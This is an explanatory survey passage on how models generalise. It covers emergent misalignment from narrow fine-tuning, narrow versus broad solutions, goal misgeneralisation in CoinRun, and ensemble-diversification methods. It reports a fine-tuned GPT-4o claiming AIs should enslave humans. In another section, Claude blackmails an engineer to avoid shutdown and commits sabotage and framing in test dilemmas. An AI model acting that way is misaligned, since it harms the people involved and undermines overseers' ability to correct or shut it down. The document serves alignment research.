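Models often learn something closer to the broad rule, a result researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should enslave humans. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of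 the time to eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time to 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to the Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice*, the team polled AI experts before publishing, and none predicted the result.

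### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training doesn't find the narrow rule. They first had to produce a model that followed it, which was difficult. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work well. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, and when the fraction was much smaller, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

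They succeeded by adding a penalty for changed behaviour on other subjects:

loss = log loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects.

Here the KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities are from the original chat model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To make the data for the other subjects, such as finance, the researchers had GPT-4o adapt each medical example.

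| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

So the model can represent the narrow rule and follow it on medical questions about as reliably as the broad one. With a weaker penalty, some models only seemed to have learned the narrow rule. They gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, but did once the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

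### Efficiency and stability

To compare the two solutions, Soligo and colleagues kept the chat model's weights fixed and trained three kinds of small add-on, each attached to one of the model's 48 layers. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the model adds to its internal values at that layer, whatever the input. A rank-1 *LoRA adapter* measures the layer's input along one direction and adds a proportional amount along another. A rank-32 adapter does this with 32 pairs of directions.

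*Efficiency* means reaching a low training loss with a small add-on. An add-on's size is its *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The researchers multiplied each trained add-on by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each one. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad solutions.

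*Stability* means that small changes to the add-on do little damage. The researchers replaced each add-on x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much noise to mix in. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, so the test changes the add-on's direction without changing its size. For all three kinds of add-on, and at every level of noise, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad solution's.

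We can translate both measures into bits. Suppose our prior for each number in the add-on is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Describing an add-on of norm r then takes r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, plus a constant that is the same for every add-on of that kind. The first term is about 72 bits for a norm of 10σ and about 104 for a norm of 12σ, so the smaller add-on is about four billion times as probable under the prior. A stable solution needs fewer bits because it tolerates noise, so its numbers can be less precise. If the broad solution tolerates twice as much noise in each of 1,000 directions, we can write each of those numbers with one bit less. For the same reason, a stable solution fills a larger share of weight space.

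These figures are only illustrative, and a small norm can reflect salience instead of a short description. That may be what happened here, because the broad solution changed the weights less than the narrow one, but its answers were about twice as far from the original model's in KL divergence, even on medical questions.

Soligo and colleagues also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical advice. The models returned to the broad rule. Some movement in this direction is expected, because a penalty usually raises the loss on the original data, and removing it lets gradient descent lower that loss again. But training would have stayed near the narrow solution if that solution had its own valley in the loss landscape, so the result shows that it did not.

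Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for such a valley with a different dataset, risky financial advice. They varied how the training step size changed over time, including schedules that repeatedly raised it again. A run with lower training loss than another and better behavior on unrelated questions might have produced a narrower rule. A few runs seemed to meet both conditions, but the differences shrank as the researchers tested more questions. Across most of their models and datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same valley, so a narrower solution could still exist elsewhere.

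### Why a rule with fewer conditions can be cheaper

The narrow rule, "behave badly on medical questions", is the broad rule, "behave badly", with a condition added. This comparison would mean little for a network that starts from random weights, because the network would have to learn the vast range of bad behaviour piece by piece. A pretrained model has already learned it from text that includes many villains and swindlers, but few people who are dangerous on medical questions and decent on everything else. Specifying the broad rule therefore takes only a pointer to bad behaviour. The narrow rule also needs a pointer to medicine, which would add about 50 bits by Carlsmith's rough estimate.

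This count depends on which concepts the model has, as it does for green and grue. A model that already had the concept of a quack who is otherwise a good citizen could encode the narrow rule with a single pointer. The experiments suggest that chat models lack this concept, or that training can't reach it as easily.

Other results suggest that concepts from pretraining play a role. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that the broad solution has more influence on how a model predicts ordinary pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal values for a question before harmful fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the model behaved on different questions after it. The rest presumably depends partly on the fine-tuning data, because different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

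Forgetting earlier safety training during fine-tuning might explain some of the broad misalignment, but it can't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues found some support for forgetting when they fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. However, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), bad advice on many subjects, including car maintenance, caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Bad advice also had this effect on "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

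### A condition that misfires

A rival explanation is that the narrow rule fits the training data less well because the model cannot always tell when the rule applies. Suppose a model gives bad advice only on medical questions, and someone asks about a pain in the jaw. If the model is unsure whether the question is medical or dental, it has to split its probability between good and bad advice, which a model that always gives bad advice does not have to do.

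A few very low probabilities can greatly raise a model's average log loss. Suppose a broad model gives the harmful training answer a probability of 90% on every question, for a loss of 0.15 bits each time. A narrow model gives it 95% on the 98% of questions that it classifies as medical, but only 0.1% on the others. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 93%, but its loss is almost ten bits on each question it misclassifies. Its average loss is therefore 0.27 bits, so training favours the broad model.

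One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also treat every doubtful case as medical, which would fit the training data without making it praise dictators. The objection seems right about obvious mistakes in recognising medical questions, but small differences in confidence could still lead training to favour the broad rule.

We could test the two explanations by sorting the training questions by how medical they seem. If misfires raise the narrow solution's loss, most of the extra loss should come from borderline questions, and the broad rule should lose its advantage in a dataset without them. If the condition itself requires a larger weight norm, the broad rule should keep its advantage in that dataset. The efficiency measurements don't show which explanation is right, because a more precise condition may also require larger weights.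 The two explanations would then partly overlap, since reducing the norm would make the condition less precise and cause more misfires.

### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Even the model trained only on bad medical advice gave acceptable answers to most of the general questions, so "behave badly whatever the question" overstates what these models learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models misbehave less as questions become less like the training data. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal values were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and harmfulness had an average correlation of −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the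 correlation for single prompts is probably weaker.

Models prompted to be evil showed no consistent trend of this kind, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil character. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the format of the data was changed, with bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences rewritten as computer code, or insecure code rewritten as advice.

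Different datasets can also teach different broad rules. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with misaligned answers, and remove it. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

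Schreiber and Goldstein found that the order in which models learn the rules depends on the dataset. With insecure code, only two of 12 open models became broadly misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. With bad medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, after learning an average of only 39% of the task.

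The coding result does not fit easily with the idea that the broad rule is simpler, since networks usually learn simpler rules first. The models may have first learned a habit specific to code, which the broad rule replaced only when further training rewarded a more efficient solution. The medical result is less informative, because many of the test questions were about harm and safety and so resembled the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates also shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that researchers still disagree about why models generalise so broadly.

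### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Training on good examples often doesn't generalize as easily as training on harmful ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. Those chats fit both the rule "behave well" and the narrower rule "behave well in chats". In the dilemmas, where Claude did have tools, some versions blackmailed the engineer.

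The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after this training, averaged over three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more of the model's ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
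| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last dataset looks least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. This result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

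Training on documents can help too. In another experiment, texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. A similar method was less successful in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs.

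Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that even safe examples from a single subject can teach habits that don't carry over to other subjects.

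### What could reconcile the two findings

Part of the difference may lie in how researchers describe their results. They call a model broadly misaligned if it misbehaves in 20% of its answers to unrelated questions, but they call safety training a failure if the model behaves well in 80% of new situations. They could describe the results this way even if good and bad behaviour fade at the same rate with distance from the training data.

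The examples also differ in how much information they carry. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test dilemmas, so an example that shows only the good choice carries about 0.36 bits. If a chat model would give a piece of harmful medical advice only 1% of the time, an example of that advice carries 6.6 bits. Training on good examples may therefore generalize poorly because the model's existing rule already fits them. This would explain why training on the model's own unprompted answers to the dilemmas helped little, while training on answers with better reasoning helped a great deal.

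Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation lies outside its safety training. A dilemma about an AI facing shutdown reads like the start of a science-fiction story, in which the AI often behaves badly. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI had a different name. On this account, bad medical advice points to a broad concept that the model already has, while ordinary safety training may only teach it how one character behaves in chats. Documents about that character can broaden the model's concept of it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

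Good behaviour can also spread quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. The original chat model behaved well on most subjects, so the examples may only have had to return the model to a rule it already had.

A direct test would apply Soligo and colleagues' method to good behaviour. Researchers could start with a model that behaves well about half the time, and train it on good medical advice in one run and equally surprising bad advice in another. In each case they would also use the penalty to force a narrow solution, then compare its norm and stability with those of the solution found without the penalty. If the broad solution has the same advantage in both cases, the differences above probably come from the starting model and the choice of examples. If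 it has an advantage only for bad advice, pretraining has given the model a more efficient concept of bad behaviour than of good.

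## Ensembles trained to disagree, from CoinRun to image classifiers

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and tries to reach a coin without hitting monsters or other obstacles. Researchers use it to study *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the coin is always at the right end in training, at least two rules, "get the coin" and "go right", earn the same reward.

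Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralisation* means an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

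An agent that always runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, and a script that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding obstacles.

A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to seek it wherever it was. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

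In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary training can miss rare levels of this kind. If the two goals differ on only one level in 1,000, an agent with the wrong goal can still earn 99.9% of the possible reward. They propose repeatedly choosing levels on which the agent has high *regret*, meaning it earns much less than the best possible agent would. This worked better than ordinary training, though not every time. The method requires a reliable reward on the levels where the goals differ, which trainers don't have if they can judge only easy cases.

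### Which goal an agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The researchers trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object and then on another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 new environments, one for each pair of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. The cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black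 the weakest. Which feature an agent learns therefore seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, so a general preference for shape or for colour would not predict both studies' results.

Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring valued red more, and rings less, than an agent whose first object was another colour. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history with a simple model, but only in small mazes with a few known features.

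### Two rules in one network

Trainers can make a network learn several rules and then choose one, instead of predicting which rule it will learn. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network could classify them by the animal or by the background. The trainers also have unlabelled photos, including some of cows in deserts.

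DivDis trains one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled photos, but the heads should give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. The quantity to minimise is

Σ (log loss of head i on labelled photos) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ KL(answers of head i ‖ expected answers),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. I(i, j) is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

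I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is how often head i answers a while head j answers b. Suppose each head answers "cow" half the time. The mutual information is one bit if they always agree. It is also one bit if they always disagree, because one answer still determines the other. It is zero if the answers are independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that reverses another's answers uses the same feature.

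A head could also make the mutual information zero by answering "cow" for every unlabelled photo. The last term discourages this by penalizing a head when the frequencies of its answers differ from the expected ones, usually those in the training labels. If cows and camels are expected equally often, a head that always answers "cow" gets a penalty of one bit.

The trainers then label the photos on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, though a single label was enough in one test. Trainers can also choose a head by checking which part of an image each one relies on. This takes no extra labels, but they need to know which part should matter.

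One test used photos of water birds and land birds. In the labelled photos, every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model found hardest:

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better network | 36.0% |
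| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between independent networks hardly helped, presumably because both had learned to use the background. Networks that share a strong bias towards one rule learn that rule even if they start from different random weights. DivDis also reached over 75% accuracy on Shah and colleagues' images of digits above vehicles, where the other methods did no better than chance.

### One model after another

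Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains complete models one at a time. The first model trains normally. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. For a task with two answers, 0 and 1, its loss is

log loss on labelled inputs + α × average of −ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for an unlabelled input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models give different answers if each draws its answer at random. If both give "cow" a probability of 90%, the penalty for that photo is 1.71. If the second gives it only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

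The table shows test accuracy when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images. For D-BAT, it shows the test accuracy of whichever of two models had the higher validation accuracy.

| Images | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digits above clothes | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digits above vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumour scans from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
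| Birds, with some mismatched backgrounds in training | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Everyday objects in 65 categories | 50.4% | 51.1% |

D-BAT helped most on the first three datasets, which were built so that a shortcut would fit every training label. Among the more natural datasets, only the tumour scans showed a large gain. Accuracy on the digits above vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

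The second model can also meet D-BAT's requirements without learning a new feature. If it can distinguish labelled from unlabelled images, it can match the first model's predictions on the labelled ones and reverse them on the unlabelled ones. This rule is grue-like, but depends on the image's source instead of the date. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when distinguishing the two sets is easier than learning another useful feature.

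### How many labels it takes to choose

Suppose training produces K rules, one of which is right on every hard input. If trainers can find an input on which half the rules output "yes" and half output "no", one correct label eliminates half of them. If they can keep splitting the remaining rules evenly, about log₂ K labels are enough, which is three for eight rules or ten for 1,024. Uneven splits take more labels. If only one rule differs from the rest on each input, choosing among eight rules could take seven.

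Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun using their proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any rewards. ACE compared these levels with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each function and choose between them, which provided one bit of information. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

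This agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the script. It had clearly learned something about the coin, and it sometimes turned back to collect one it had passed. But it missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem seems too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard to tell how often it would find the intended goal in other games.

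Saving labels depends on having a short list of rules to choose from. With 100 hard inputs and two possible answers for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, and choosing among all of them takes log₂ 2¹⁰⁰ = 100 labels, one for every input. A method such as DivDis can use far fewer labels only if the network's inductive bias puts the intended rule on the short list.

The method also depends on correct labels for hard inputs, where people are least reliable. Random mistakes are manageable. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five labels picks the wrong one of two rules less than 1% of the time. Shared mistakes are worse. If people are wrong on 60% of the inputs where the rules differ, a majority of five labels picks the wrong rule about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. If one rule gives true answers and the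 other predicts what people would say, people's labels will favour the second.

Trainers could look for inputs where the rules disagree and a careful investigation would show which rule is right. In the cow example, someone could zoom in on the animal. This helps only if the rule that is right on those inputs is also right on the inputs that nobody can check.

### Disagreement can be arbitrary

Rules can disagree without any of them being useful. Suppose the right answers to four hard inputs are all 0, and training produces seven rules that answer 1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010, 0110 and 1001. Any two of these rules agree on at most two inputs, so the ensemble is very diverse, but no rule gets more than two answers right.

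Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. For n hard inputs with two possible answers, there can be 2n − 1 rules that do no better than chance, any two of which agree on at most half the inputs. So diversity alone can't ensure that an ensemble includes a good rule.

They also found that DivDis and D-BAT work best on different unlabelled data. The difference depends on r, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. The intended rule disagrees with the shortcut on the other inputs. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every input, so it favours the intended rule most when r = 0. DivDis rewards independence, so with two equally common answers it works best when r = 0.5. On the images of digits above vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as r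 moved away from each method's best value. Trainers would struggle to choose the better method in advance, because measuring r requires correct labels.

The network's design and pretraining mattered too. Replacing the best pretrained model with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no model was best on both datasets in that test. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones:

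| Network trained with D-BAT | First unlabelled set | Second unlabelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet18, a standard image network | 56.7% | 77.0% |

The researchers designed the two sets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. It probably happens because each network tends to learn a different shortcut. D-BAT pushes the second model away from the rule the first one learned, which leads to the intended rule only when those two rules give opposite answers on the unlabelled images.

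Training more models to get five rules instead of two produced no meaningful improvement, even though these tests assumed that someone would always choose the best rule in the ensemble.

### Making large ensembles cheaper

Comparing every pair of models also takes much more computation as the ensemble grows, since five models form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, compared only one random pair at each training step and trained just the last two layers of each model. They also needed no unlabelled images, because they encouraged the models to disagree on training examples that were difficult for the ensemble.

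They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photos. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and other unusual depictions of the same objects, a single model was right 44.7% of the time. Averaging five diverse models raised this to 48.7%, and averaging 50 raised it to 53.8%. But when the researchers picked the best model from an ensemble of five, models trained independently with different settings did about as well.

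The method is less useful for the problem of hard questions when it uses difficult training examples. If a shortcut gives the right answer on every labelled example, even the difficult ones contain no evidence against it. Models can still disagree on the difficult examples, but their disagreement may not involve the feature that matters later.

### Acting only where the rules agree

Trainers who can't tell which rule is right can have a system act only when its candidate rules agree, or have it try to satisfy all of them. Armstrong and colleagues built a "prudent" CoinRun agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin 65.4% of the time without a human choosing between the rewards. Compromise is easy in this game because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right. Compromise wouldn't help if a diamond counted as safe under one rule and stolen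 under the other.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for acting on agreement that comes with a guarantee. It combines k models, of which at least s should be safe, although nobody needs to know which ones:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce a candidate answer.
2. Find the probability that each model gives this answer. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
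3. If the answer is rejected, try again, up to R times in total. If no answer passes, abstain.

The combined system's chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If each of those models gives an unsafe answer one time in a million and R = 10, the combined system does so at most one time in 100,000, even if the other models are malicious.

An ensemble trained to disagree may contain only one good rule, so s = 1. If every rule gives a definite answer, the method then accepts an answer only when all the rules agree. That protects against a shortcut as long as the intended rule is in the ensemble. However, one arbitrary rule can make the system abstain on almost every hard input. If all the rules share a mistake, the system will make it too. For example, an ensemble of human simulators would agree that the diamond behind the perfect screen was safe.

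A system that abstains can ask a person for help, but a single agent may ask at the wrong time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent consult an expert when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal values didn't represent the coin, so a misplaced coin wouldn't make it uncertain.

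Disagreement between models can signal that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five kinds of image and tested them on other kinds. Ordinary ensembles often gave an answer more than 90% probability, while D-BAT ensembles, whose models are trained to disagree, mostly stayed below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar kinds was nearly the same, at 92% and 91.2%.

Too much disagreement makes an ensemble useless as a classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues' best ensemble for detecting corrupted photos, such as blurred ones, distinguished mildly corrupted photos from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the best ordinary ensemble. But even on normal photos, its five models almost always gave five different answers, and the ensemble classified only 1% of these photos correctly.

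### Ensembles of language models

Language models trained on the same data can disagree even when they aren't trained to. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. All ten learned from the same human preferences, but they scored the same answers differently. Trainers could use such differences to decide which answers to check more closely.

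Agreement is less informative than disagreement. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models programming problems with incomplete descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. For 50% to 73% of the problems in one set, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved the same way. They all followed one reading of an ambiguous description, so comparing them would not have revealed the ambiguity.

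Using different models may add little variety. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that 16 language models from ten families, asked to interpret psychotherapy cases, produced the equivalent of only 1.69 distinct interpretations on average, compared with 1.43 from sampling one model repeatedly.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. They split the part of the loss that a better model could avoid:

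average avoidable loss of the members = loss removed by combining them + avoidable loss that remains.

The first term on the right comes from disagreement, while the second includes errors that all members share. Both shrink as models grow, the first more slowly. By their estimates for the Qwen models, making the members ten times larger reduces the first term by about 24% and the second by about 47%. Disagreement in ensembles of larger models should therefore reveal a greater share of the remaining error.

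These figures measure how well the models predict text, not whether one member has learned a better rule for hard questions, which is the goal of DivDis and D-BAT.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their early training. The least compute-intensive way to build such an ensemble is to fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model. But the copies would start with the same concepts and many of the same mistakes, so their agreement on a hard question would be weak evidence that the answer is right.
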